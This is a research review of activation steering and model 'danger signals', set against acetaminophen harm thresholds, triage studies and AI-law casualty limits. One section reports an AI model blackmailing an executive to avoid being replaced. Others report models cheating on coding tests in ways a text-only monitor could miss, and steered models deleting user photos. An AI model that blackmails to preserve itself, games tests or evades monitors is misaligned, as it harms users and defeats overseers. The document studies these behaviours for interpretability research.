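Steering could also help measure the scaling curve. In this example, adding 0.2 to the signal changes the advice as much as doubling the dose does. For each dose, an experimenter could look for the added strength at which the model recommends emergency help half the time. With the logarithmic signal, the strengths for the six doses from 500 to 16,000 mg would fall in equal steps: 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. With the linear signal, they would be 0.5, 0.47, 0.40, 0.27, 0.02 and −0.5. The experimenter doesn't need to know the response curve, because all the doses are compared at the same level of behaviour. But the method assumes that an added amount affects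 the model just as a natural rise of the same size would.

### The shape of the response

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives response curves for a simplified language model and tests the predictions on eleven real ones. In the simplified model, the added vector changes the raw score of each possible next token in proportion to the steering strength *α*. The model then converts these scores into probabilities with a version of the logistic function that handles many options, so the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve. For the real models, the paper used another model to check whether concepts such as joy or evil appeared in the output, and most of the resulting curves were also S-shaped.

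As *α* increases, however, most individual words related to the concept become more likely at first, then less likely as a few others take up most of the probability. Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. When *α* is near zero, this damage grows with the square of *α*, so doubling *α* roughly quadruples the damage but only about doubles the effect.

At high strengths, damage to the model's output can overwhelm the intended effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the expression of a personality trait peaks at a low or moderate strength and then declines, while coherence falls as strength increases. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the strengths at which the behaviour flips, steering works best and the output collapses.

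The curve can also differ between traits in the same model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths and settled into a new pattern at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's habit of consulting the user. Neither the length of the vector nor how well its probe fit predicted the shape of the curve. A probe could therefore measure danger accurately but poorly predict how behaviour changes with the signal.

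A single number can hide these differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the average response at seven strengths. A smooth climb and a sudden step can produce the same slope. The average can also rise while the responses to some inputs move in the wrong direction, so the paper counts those inputs separately.

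### Blackmail in Claude

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of the model used blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the snapshot's rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

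The "angry" vector raised the blackmail rate at moderate strengths. At high strengths, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Counting only blackmail would therefore show a decline, even though the model was still doing harm.

Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps because it removed the model's hesitation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also produced extreme replies in favour of blackmail. The two vectors therefore don't seem to simply measure opposite ends of one scale from calm to fearful, since reducing them should then have had opposite effects. A stronger signal of alarm could make a model more reckless or more careful, depending on which vector the researcher chooses.

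In another test, Claude had to write code that met impossible requirements. Adding the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. Sometimes the "desperate" vector increased cheating without any sign of emotion in the text, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss the change.

The "desperate" signal also rose without steering when the model reasoned that it had seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. It fell again when the model went back to ordinary emails. This natural rise and the steering results together are stronger evidence that the signal influences the model's behavior than either would be alone. But none of these experiments changed the "afraid" signal while Claude answered a message about an overdose, so they don't show that this signal shapes its medical advice.

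### A reversed result in Llama

Anthropic also used emotion vectors to steer Claude's preferences among 64 activities, and vectors for pleasant emotions made the steered activities more attractive. In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong repeated this test on Llama 3.1 8B with 35 emotions. For each emotion, Hong measured how closely the vector's reading without steering tracked the model's preferences, and how far steering with the vector shifted those preferences. The correlation between these two measures was 0.85 in Claude and −0.96 in Llama. Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved Llama's preferences in the expected direction.

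The effects in Llama were also tiny. Hong measured preferences with Elo ratings, which turn the results of paired comparisons into scores. Steering Claude with "blissful" raised the average rating of the steered activities by 212 points, while steering Llama with "content" lowered it by 4.6. Steering with "hostile" lowered the average by 303 points in Claude and raised it by 0.7 in Llama. So the correlation of −0.96 describes a regular pattern among very small changes.

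Hong attributes the reversed sign to Llama's safety training. Pleasant emotions raised the ratings of helpful activities but lowered those of unsafe ones by more, so the average fell. Safety training may explain part of the result, but it can't explain all of it, because a smaller trial run on the same model had given a correlation of 0.87, with the expected sign for all ten emotions checked.

Hong's explanation for the small effects is also incomplete, because Llama's ratings cover a range about 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the shift for the pleasant emotion was about 46 times smaller. Hong used only one strength, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker or stronger one would have increased the effect or changed its sign.

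### Fear and unsafe buildings

A fear direction can change a model's judgement of danger without making it more accurate. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Zhou derived the fear direction from emotional scenes, excluding images of disasters and damaged buildings. Without steering, the model identified 27 per cent of the unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms. Adding the fear direction increased the share to 76 per cent, and subtracting it stopped the model from calling any building unsafe.

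Zhou separated the model's ability to tell unsafe buildings from the others, *d*′, from its criterion, the amount of evidence it needs before it calls a building unsafe. With steering, the criterion fell from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model needed much less evidence, but *d*′ also fell, from 1.52 to 1.03. These figures imply that the steered model gave the unsafe label to about 10 of the 28 buildings that were not in the unsafe class.

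Steering with random or happiness directions had no significant effect. But Zhou could not find a usable steering strength for sadness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect is specific to fear or would occur with any unpleasant emotion.

If a danger signal worked similarly for drug doses, strengthening it would make the model warn at lower doses, but it would not help the model distinguish a dangerous dose from a lethal one.

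### The pain direction

*The Pain Axis*, in its October 2026 version, steered 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts described neutral events, such as putting an object in a drawer, and ended with "I feel:". Negative strengths produced words such as "calm" but also "concerned". At a strength of 0.5, the models began to describe distress, and at higher strengths they wrote about worthlessness and failure. At a strength of 3, most produced repetition or nonsense. These changes came in the same order in all 25 models, but some models became incoherent at a strength of 1 and others only at 2 or 3.

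The researchers then gave three Qwen 2.5 models a choice between two buttons. In the main tests of harmful deletions, models steered with the pain vector chose to delete something valuable in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent without steering. These rates may not apply to the public versions of the models, because the researchers had fine-tuned theirs to stop deflecting questions about their own states. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter model, with all the added vectors at the same length.

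| Harmful choice | Alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos | Do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos | Turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos | Delete the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete the model's own weights | Do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
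| Delete the model's own weights | Turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

Fear had no more effect here than a random vector. The 72-billion-parameter model deleted photos in 22 per cent of trials with the fear vector, compared with 11 per cent with random vectors and 51 per cent with the pain vector. A direction that strongly affects judgements about buildings can therefore have little effect on a choice between actions, although the two experiments also used different models and different fear directions.

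These choices do not show that the steered model prefers harm. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times on 52 per cent of prompts. Steering may simply make the model more likely to name the harmful option, whatever the question.

The effect of changing the signal's strength was far from linear. At half the usual strength, most choices barely changed. At the usual strength, the model chose to delete photos rather than do nothing in 75 per cent of trials. At 1.5 times the usual strength, it did so in 40 per cent of trials when the harmful button came first and 71 per cent when it came second.

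The pain and fear directions also respond differently depending on who is being harmed. *The Pain Axis* measured both signals in conversations without steering and reported them as z-scores. When users insulted, threatened or dismissed the model, pain averaged +0.43 and fear +0.16. When users described their own suffering, pain averaged −0.60 and fear +0.38. Conversations with users in physical pain had the lowest pain reading of all 21 categories. The fear direction is therefore a better measure for a message about an overdose, because the pain signal might fall as the user's situation got worse.

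It is less certain that the pain direction represents harm to the model itself. The difference remained when the researchers swapped the user and assistant roles, so the direction may track harm to whoever speaks next.

### Can models read the strength of a signal?

If models could report the size of their own danger signals, researchers could compare those reports with probe readings. In one experiment, researchers injected concepts such as "cat" into five open models at different strengths. They scaled the strengths to the largest injection at which each model could still do simple arithmetic. The conversation included examples of injections labelled low, medium or high, and the model had to label a new one.

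With enough examples, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B almost always labelled the signal's strength correctly. They also gave sensible labels to strengths that had not appeared in the examples, which suggests they were following a continuous quantity. The other three models learned less well and did not generalise. None of the models needed extra training, so information about the strength was already in their activations.

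In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama 3.1 8B, without worked examples, which injection was stronger. With injections at layer 3, the model was right 83 per cent of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73 per cent for strengths of 2 and 6. Both pairs differ by 4, but 2 and 6 have the larger ratio, so Weber's law predicts better performance on that pair. This is only one comparison at one layer, but it doesn't support a ratio-based scale.

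Llama did no better than chance for injections at layers 15 to 30. Hong read Llama's emotion signals at layer 21, within that range.

Simply asking a model whether it notices an injection can be misleading. Llama appeared to detect injections 97 per cent of the time at the highest strength and the earliest layer, but Hahami and colleagues found that the same injections pushed it just as far towards "yes" when they asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also found that stronger injections make small models more likely to say yes, but no better at detecting the injected concept.

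A model might also sense a general disturbance instead of the strength of a particular concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 could notice concept vectors at a strength of 2, but it noticed random vectors only once they were as long as a concept vector at a strength of 8. Length alone therefore does not explain detection.

Fear may be an especially hard case. In a further test, each of the five open models had to double the answer to a sum whenever it detected a specified emotion. Gemma 4 31B did much better with anger, joy, sadness and love than with fear and disgust. Models' ability to label injected strengths is therefore weak evidence that they could report their own danger signals accurately.

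### Natural signals and added ones

Steering often pushes activations far beyond their usual range. Hong added a vector half as long as the average activation. If an activation of average length starts at right angles to the vector, adding the vector raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.45. Claude's readings without steering in the number experiments are less than a fifth of that.

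Some experiments use much stronger injections. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses injections up to four times as long as a typical activation. At that strength, the cosine between the injected vector and the resulting activation is about 0.97. Once the model rescales the activation, as most language models do before each processing step, the original content shrinks to about a quarter of its former size. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at extremely high strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. A threshold or plateau at such strengths may therefore come from damage caused by steering rather than from the model's normal response to danger.

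Even a clear steering effect shows only that a signal can influence behaviour, not that it does so without steering. In *The Pain Axis*, the researchers also offered the model the harmful button after 140 conversations in which users had mistreated it. These conversations raised the pain signal without steering, but the model never pressed the button in 560 choices. The rise may have been too small, since steering at half strength also had little effect, or the model may not use the natural signal for this choice.

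Removing a signal tests whether the model depends on it. When the researchers removed the pain directions from all 25 models, 24 of them replied to hostile users much as before. This is only weak evidence that the signal is unimportant, because the models had shown little distress before the removal.

Research on how models represent time gives another reason to treat the two curves separately. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) varied when an event would happen, from tomorrow to 500 years away. In seven models, a signal for the length of time followed a roughly logarithmic curve, which explained more than 90 per cent of the variation on average. But the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that represented time most strongly were almost entirely different from those that controlled how the model responded to it. A danger signal could likewise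 follow a smooth curve in parts of the model that have little effect on its reply.

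## Whether the curves match real harm thresholds

A danger signal can rise steadily with the dose, yet most of the rise might come at doses that injure almost no one. To check, a researcher needs to compare the signal with a harm function, a curve that relates the dose to the damage it does. Acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol, is a good test case because toxicologists have studied its effects on the liver for decades.

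### How harm grows with a dose

The liver turns a small share of each dose of acetaminophen into a toxic by-product and neutralises it with glutathione. Extra tablets do little damage until glutathione runs low, when the by-product starts to injure liver cells. For one person, the curve of harm against dose is therefore almost flat at first and then steep.

Harm rises steeply at different doses for different people. When toxicologists plot the share of people injured against the logarithm of the dose, they typically get an S-shaped curve, which is a running total of everyone's thresholds. The curve would be smooth even if each person's threshold were sharp. In the illustrative harm curve used earlier, a Hill curve with a half-point of 10,000 mg and an exponent of 4, a tenth of people have thresholds below about 5,800 mg and another tenth above about 17,300 mg.

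Some of this variation is hard to predict. Liver damage has occurred even at recommended doses of paracetamol (acetaminophen), for reasons that remain unclear (Chiew, Reith and colleagues, 2019, *Updated guidelines for the management of paracetamol poisoning*). Age, alcohol, prolonged fasting, other medicines and genetics may all contribute.

A well-calibrated danger signal should therefore follow a fairly gentle S-shaped curve when a message gives only the dose. If the message also gives details that narrow down the person's threshold, such as body weight, the curve should shift and become steeper.

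### Three measures of calibration

Threshold calibration is how closely the doses at which the signal rises match those at which harm rises. Three measures describe it:

- The half-point is the dose at which the signal has covered half of its range.
- The steepness is the rise in the signal over one doubling of the dose, centred on the half-point.
- The wording spread is how much the signal varies between equivalent descriptions of a dose, such as 8 g, 8,000 mg and 16 tablets of 500 mg.

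The table shows the first two measures for the curves from the six-dose example. Each of the three signals is 0 at 500 mg and 1 at 16,000 mg.

| Curve | Half-point | Steepness |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic signal | 2,800 mg | 0.20 |
| Square-root signal | 5,500 mg | 0.25 |
| Linear signal | 8,250 mg | 0.38 |
| Illustrative harm | 10,000 mg | 0.60 |

The logarithmic signal does most of its rising too early. Between 8,000 and 16,000 mg it gains only 0.2 while harm gains about 0.58.

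Half-points can mislead when a signal follows a straight line or a logarithm, because neither levels off and the half-point therefore depends on the highest dose tested. If the doses continued to 64,000 mg, the logarithmic half-point would move to about 5,700 mg and the linear one to 32,250 mg, even though the model hadn't changed. The harm curve levels off, so its half-point, about 9,400 mg over the six doses, would barely move. A researcher whose signal doesn't level off should report the dose range along with the half-point.

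A misplaced half-point is also easier to correct than a shallow slope, because a monitoring system can put its cut-off anywhere. On the logarithmic signal, a cut-off of 0.86 corresponds to 10,000 mg. But if rewording a message moves the signal by a standard deviation of 0.1, a monitor with that cut-off would flag messages reporting 7,100 mg about 16 per cent of the time. If the signal followed the harm curve, with the same scatter and a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor would flag those messages about 0.1 per cent of the time.

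The difference in signal between wordings of the same dose is easiest to interpret as a change in dose. For example, if a logarithmic signal rises by 0.2 with each doubling of the dose, and is 0.80 for "8,000 mg" and 0.70 for "8 g", the gap of 0.1 equals half a doubling. Changing the unit therefore lowers the signal as much as cutting the dose to about 5,700 mg would.

### Clinical limits for acetaminophen

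Acetaminophen has several dose limits, which serve different purposes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a maximum of 4,000 mg in 24 hours for anyone aged 12 or over in its consumer advice, *Acetaminophen*. Some labels set a lower limit. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists a daily limit of 3,000 mg for Tylenol Extra Strength and a single dose of 1,000 mg.

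Guidelines for hospital referral use higher figures. *Out-of-hospital assessment and triage of paracetamol (acetaminophen) exposure* (Fox, Dalton and colleagues, 2025) reports the consensus of 21 panellists from the United States and Canada, who recommend sending a person to an emergency department if they take 10 g of paracetamol or 200 mg per kilogram of body weight, whichever is less, within 24 hours. Chiew and colleagues use the same figures for Australia and New Zealand.

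In contrast, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Paracetamol Overdose*, last reviewed in March 2026, recommends the antidote, acetylcysteine, for adults and children over five who have taken at least 75 mg/kg of paracetamol. It is for medics on deployment, who can't measure paracetamol in a patient's blood and so have to rely on the reported dose.

According to the Patient.info medical reference page *Paracetamol poisoning*, severe liver damage is unlikely below 150 mg/kg and likely above 250 mg/kg. The next table converts these limits to total doses for a 70 kg adult and gives the signal at each one.

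| Limit | Dose at 70 kg | Logarithmic signal | Linear signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA daily maximum | 4,000 mg | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Antidote without a blood test (UK Ministry of Defence) | 5,250 mg | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Hospital referral (Fox and colleagues) | 10,000 mg | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Severe liver damage no longer unlikely (Patient.info) | 10,500 mg | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The logarithmic signal covers 60 per cent of its range within the permitted daily amount and rises by only 0.26 between that amount and the referral dose.

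Hong's Tylenol prompts stop at 8,000 mg and those of Scherbakov and colleagues at 9,000 mg. For a 70 kg adult, both ranges cover the daily maximum and the British treatment line but end below the North American referral line for a single overdose, so neither experiment could show whether the signal rises at that line.

Patient.info's two figures give a rough idea of the real harm curve. If "unlikely" means 10 per cent and "likely" means 90 per cent, the Hill curve through both points has an exponent of 8.6. If the words mean 25 and 75 per cent, the exponent is 4.3. The half-point is about 194 mg/kg in both cases, or 13,600 mg for a 70 kg adult. The illustrative exponent of 4 is therefore plausible, but the illustrative half-point of 10,000 mg corresponds to a body weight of about 52 kg.

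### Which threshold should the signal match?

Warnings should start below the dose that injures half of people. If missing a poisoning is 20 times as bad as sending a healthy person to hospital, referral is worthwhile once the odds of injury exceed 1 to 20. On the illustrative harm curve, this happens at about 4,700 mg, less than half the dose that injures half of people.

Chiew and colleagues say they deliberately set a low threshold for repeated excessive doses. A drawback of low thresholds is that more patients are treated. Jeong, Cha and colleagues (2022) estimated how many more in *Evaluation of cut-off values in acute paracetamol overdose*, a study of 172 patients at two South Korean hospitals that gave the antidote from 200 mg/kg or 10 g. Lowering the cut-off to about 150 mg/kg would have added 30 patients, while lowering it to 75 mg/kg would have added 101.

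The threshold for consumers is even lower, because the FDA tells anyone who thinks they have taken too much to get medical help or contact a poison centre right away. A model that urges help after 5,000 mg is consistent with this advice, even though the dose is half the referral figure. A danger signal that rises at 5,000 mg is about right if it is meant to match the point at which someone should act, but too early if it is meant to match the chance of injury. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which of these the signal is supposed to match.

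### Why milligrams alone do not fix the harm

A dose of 4,000 mg is 57 mg/kg for a 70 kg adult. For a 15 kg child it is 267 mg/kg, which is in the range where severe liver damage is likely. Dividing by body weight doesn't remove every difference between children and adults. Under the Ministry of Defence guideline, treatment starts at 150 mg/kg for children aged five and under, twice the threshold for everyone else.

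The danger also depends on how long someone takes the drug. Fox and colleagues lower their referral threshold to 6 g a day (or 150 mg/kg) when the excess lasts up to 48 hours, and to 4 g a day (or 100 mg/kg) when it lasts longer. So someone taking 4,000 mg a day is at the permitted maximum on the first day but meets the referral threshold on the third.

Delay matters at least as much, because the antidote works best early. *N-Acetylcysteine for Preventing Acetaminophen-Induced Liver Injury* describes a study of 2,540 patients in which severe liver injury developed in 6.1 per cent of those treated within 10 hours and about 26 per cent of those treated between 10 and 24 hours. In a separate group of 185 patients, *Risk Factors for Hepatotoxicity Due to Paracetamol Overdose in Adults* found that dose was associated with severe liver injury when analysed alone, but only the delay before reaching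 hospital remained significant when other factors were included.

*Drug-Induced Liver Injury* reports that some patients have no symptoms in the first 24 hours, so feeling well during this delay doesn't mean a person is safe. The cheerful user in the Tylenol prompt is therefore medically realistic, and a danger signal that falls because the user feels great would be seriously wrong.

Even the dose per kilogram explained only 41 per cent of the variation in the first blood level of the drug in the study by Jeong and colleagues. The share of patients whose level was above the British treatment line rose from 3.6 per cent at doses up to 75 mg/kg to 16.7 per cent between 75 and 200 mg/kg, and 66.7 per cent above 200 mg/kg. An extra 100 mg/kg multiplied the odds of crossing the line by about 2.2. Jeong and colleagues call dose "hardly predictive" of crossing it because the odds ratio was only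 1.008, but that ratio is for a single extra mg/kg.

Liver injury in the same patients fell as the dose rose, from 7.1 per cent in the lowest dose group to 5.9 and then 2.4 per cent. Only nine patients were injured, so the trend may be chance, but treatment could also explain it, since nearly everyone with a very high dose received the antidote. *Low rates of hepatotoxicity among Asian patients with paracetamol overdose* reports severe liver injury in only 7.3 per cent of 1,024 hospital patients, whose median dose was 10 g. These figures describe people who got care, but a danger signal for someone still at home should follow the untreated risk, which researchers can't ethically measure by withholding an antidote.

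### Tests that separate danger from size

Equivalent wordings are the simplest test. A leaflet from the Government of Canada (2016) equates the daily maximum of 4,000 mg of acetaminophen with 8 extra-strength tablets of 500 mg or 12 regular-strength tablets of 325 mg (3,900 mg, which is close enough). With "8 tablets of 500 mg" the model has to multiply, and with "12 regular-strength tablets" it also has to recall the strength. A researcher could vary the drug's name too, since "acetaminophen", "paracetamol" and the label abbreviation "APAP" all name the same drug.

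For body weight, the researcher would keep the dose at 4,000 mg and change the patient from a 70 kg adult to a 15 kg child, which makes the dose per kilogram 4.7 times as large. If the signal is logarithmic in mg/kg and gains 0.2 per doubling, it should rise by about 0.44. However, mentioning a child might raise the signal whatever the dose. To correct for this, the researcher could repeat the comparison with a dose that is safe for both, such as 150 mg, and subtract that difference from the first. The remainder should reflect the interaction between dose and weight.

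Blood glucose works as a test because a higher level can mean either more danger or less. A healthy fasting level is around 90 mg per decilitre (mg/dL). A level below 54 is seriously low and can lead to confusion or seizures, while a level of several hundred can accompany a life-threatening emergency. A signal that tracks danger should fall as glucose rises from 40 to 90 mg/dL and then rise again towards 400, so a signal that rises over the whole range is tracking the size of the number instead.

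Using two units makes this test even more useful. Many countries measure glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and 1 mmol/L equals about 18 mg/dL. A reading of 20 is dangerously low in mg/dL and very high in mmol/L. The danger signal should be high for both, but a signal for "too much sugar" should be high only for 20 mmol/L. Adding 5 mmol/L, a normal reading, would help show whether the model takes the unit into account.

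Glucose alone doesn't determine how much danger a patient is in either. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, describe a patient with type 1 diabetes and a glucose of 320 mg/dL. His blood was also too acidic, a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, which is always an emergency. In some replies ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, recognised early or mild ketoacidosis but recommended care outside hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it confused the condition with ordinary high blood sugar. Researchers could test danger signals by keeping glucose at 320 mg/dL and changing only the acidity.

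### Does a model's advice change at the right dose?

Several recent studies test medical advice against clinical limits. They measure only the models' output, and a model could represent the danger correctly but still give bad advice. None of them appears to have raised a dose in small steps to find where the advice changes.

The closest test against real harm thresholds is DoseBench, Kousar and colleagues' set of 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The correct answer is "yes" for 74 questions and "no" for 114, and the other 42 are ambiguous, usually because the user left out essential information. Eight models answered 44.8 to 62.2 per cent correctly, while always answering "no" would score 49.6 per cent. The models approved 14.0 to 60.5 per cent of the prohibited doses. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg twice a day because it checked the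 daily total but not the 1,000 mg limit for each dose.

When Kousar and colleagues added the official dosing facts to the prompt, accuracy rose for all eight models, but the median change in false approvals was zero. A reminder to check the dose, timing and missing information reduced false approvals in every model. GPT-5.4-mini's false approvals fell to zero, but it then correctly answered only about 31 of the 188 questions that had a definite answer. Fear steering in the building inspections had also increased caution without improving judgement.

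DoseBench tests the limits on drug labels, which are far below the doses that usually cause injury. It counts a single 1,500 mg dose as prohibited, though this is about 21 mg/kg for a 70 kg adult. A danger signal that perfectly matched the risk of liver damage would be low at that dose, so the model would need some other way to detect that the dose exceeds the label limit.

Tests of triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, bear more directly on real danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 versions each and compared its advice with physicians' judgements on a four-level scale. When only one level was correct, ChatGPT Health chose it 35 per cent of the time for people who could stay at home, 93 per cent for those who should see a doctor within weeks, 77 per cent for those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours, and 48 per cent for emergencies.

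This pattern resembles a curve that is too flat, with mild cases rated too high and severe ones too low, but errors at either end of a four-level scale can only go towards the middle. The emergency figure also comes from four written cases based on two conditions, and an asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a further test with stroke, anaphylaxis and two other classic emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses.

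The answer format can also move the apparent threshold. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated the test with six frontier models. On the same four emergency cases, the models gave advice that was not urgent enough 17 per cent of the time with the original prompt, 50 per cent when they answered a naturally worded message in free text, and 21 per cent when they answered that same message by choosing a letter. In every free-text miss, the model recommended same-day care, which counted as one level too low. Many of the free-text answers also told the patient to seek more urgent care if a particular sign was present, so they have no single position on the scale.

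More recent models still differ in how often their advice is not urgent enough. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of breathing problems, this happened in 8 per cent of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16 per cent from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 per cent from Grok 4.1.

Details that don't affect the danger can also change the output. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that models' recommendations shift with clinically irrelevant differences in a patient's text. Ramaswamy and colleagues found an example in ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, although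 those results did not make the patient any safer.

Models may also fail to update as evidence arrives. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) used 425 simulated and 50 clinician-written conversations in which a nurse gradually learns more about a patient. The models' urgency ratings stayed close to the level the first complaint suggested. If a danger signal behaved the same way, a user who mentioned back pain first and an overdose later might produce a lower reading than one who mentioned the overdose first.

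### Which curve is right for deaths?

How a drug's harm depends on its dose is an empirical question. The number of people killed is already a measure of harm, so how much worse it is for more people to die is partly a moral question.

If every life has equal value, then the harm of *N* deaths is *N* times the harm of one. Slovic gives this linear relationship as one defensible standard. The argument for it is that ten accidents that each kill 100 people should together be as bad as one accident that kills 1,000, and only a straight line through zero gives this result for every way of dividing up the deaths. If harm were the logarithm of the number of deaths, each of the ten accidents would have a harm of ln 100, or 4.6, for a total of 46. A single disaster that killed 10,000 people would have a harm of only 9.2, so the ten accidents would count as five times as bad even though they killed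 a tenth as many people.

Slovic's alternative is a curve that gets steeper as losses grow, because very large losses threaten the survival of a whole community. For example, under a power law with an exponent of 1.2, 10,000 deaths would be about 250 times as bad as 100 deaths, compared with 100 times under a linear curve.

A critic could object that this makes one person's death matter more because others died too. Counting the community's loss separately avoids the problem:

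harm = *vN* + *g*(*N*/*P*)

Here *v* is the harm of each death, *P* is the size of the group, and *g* is the additional loss when a large share of the group dies. On this view, the number of deaths alone does not determine the harm, just as a dose in milligrams alone does not. A disaster that kills 5,000 people could end a town of 6,000 but would not threaten the survival of a country of 60 million.

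This also complicates the refugee experiments, in which people preferred to save 4,500 lives in a small camp rather than a large one. The preference is a mistake if only the number of lives matters, but part of it may be reasonable if the survival of a group matters too. That defence is less convincing for the students who set a higher minimum number of lives to be saved for deadlier diseases, because patients with the same disease don't usually form a community.

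A compressed danger signal could still be useful, even though neither standard is compressed. Suppose a signal covers everything from one death to eight billion on a scale from 0 to 1, and varies by about 0.1 with the wording of the prompt. On a linear scale, a million deaths would produce a reading of about 0.0001, which that variation would hide. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in deaths would add about 0.1. The signal could then serve as an alarm, while the model did the arithmetic in its written reasoning, using the exact figures in the prompt. Slovic recommends something similar for people. He argues that we can't trust moral feelings alone to motivate action against genocide, and that moral argument, law and institutions have to compensate for their failings.

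A compressed signal can lead a model to the worse option if it drives the choice directly. A 10 per cent chance of losing a million lives has an expected toll of 100,000, so it is far worse than a certain loss of 1,000. But if harm is the natural logarithm of the toll, the gamble has an expected harm of only 1.4, while the certain loss has a harm of 6.9. A model that minimised expected harm would therefore gamble. In the experiments with money, GPT-5 nano almost always chose the option with the higher expected value, even though its isolated ratings were strongly compressed. So compressed ratings can coexist with choices that favour the higher expected value, at least when the stakes are a few pounds.

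### Deaths and damage in AI law

Laws on catastrophic AI risk set specific thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

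No published experiment appears to show a danger signal, rating or choice that jumps at any of these figures. A signal that followed the logarithmic scale from one death to eight billion would reach 17 per cent of its range at 50 deaths and 20 per cent at 100, without a jump at either point.

A danger signal that rose suddenly at the legal threshold would be poorly calibrated to harm, since the fifty-first death is no worse than the fiftieth. Like a referral dose, the threshold determines when someone has to act. A company that wanted a monitor to detect legally catastrophic risks could have it extract the number of casualties from the text and compare it with the number in the statute.

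A researcher looking for a jump at New York's figure would also have to rule out the digit-count effect that Cacioli found at 100, for example by comparing "eight dozen" deaths with "nine dozen".
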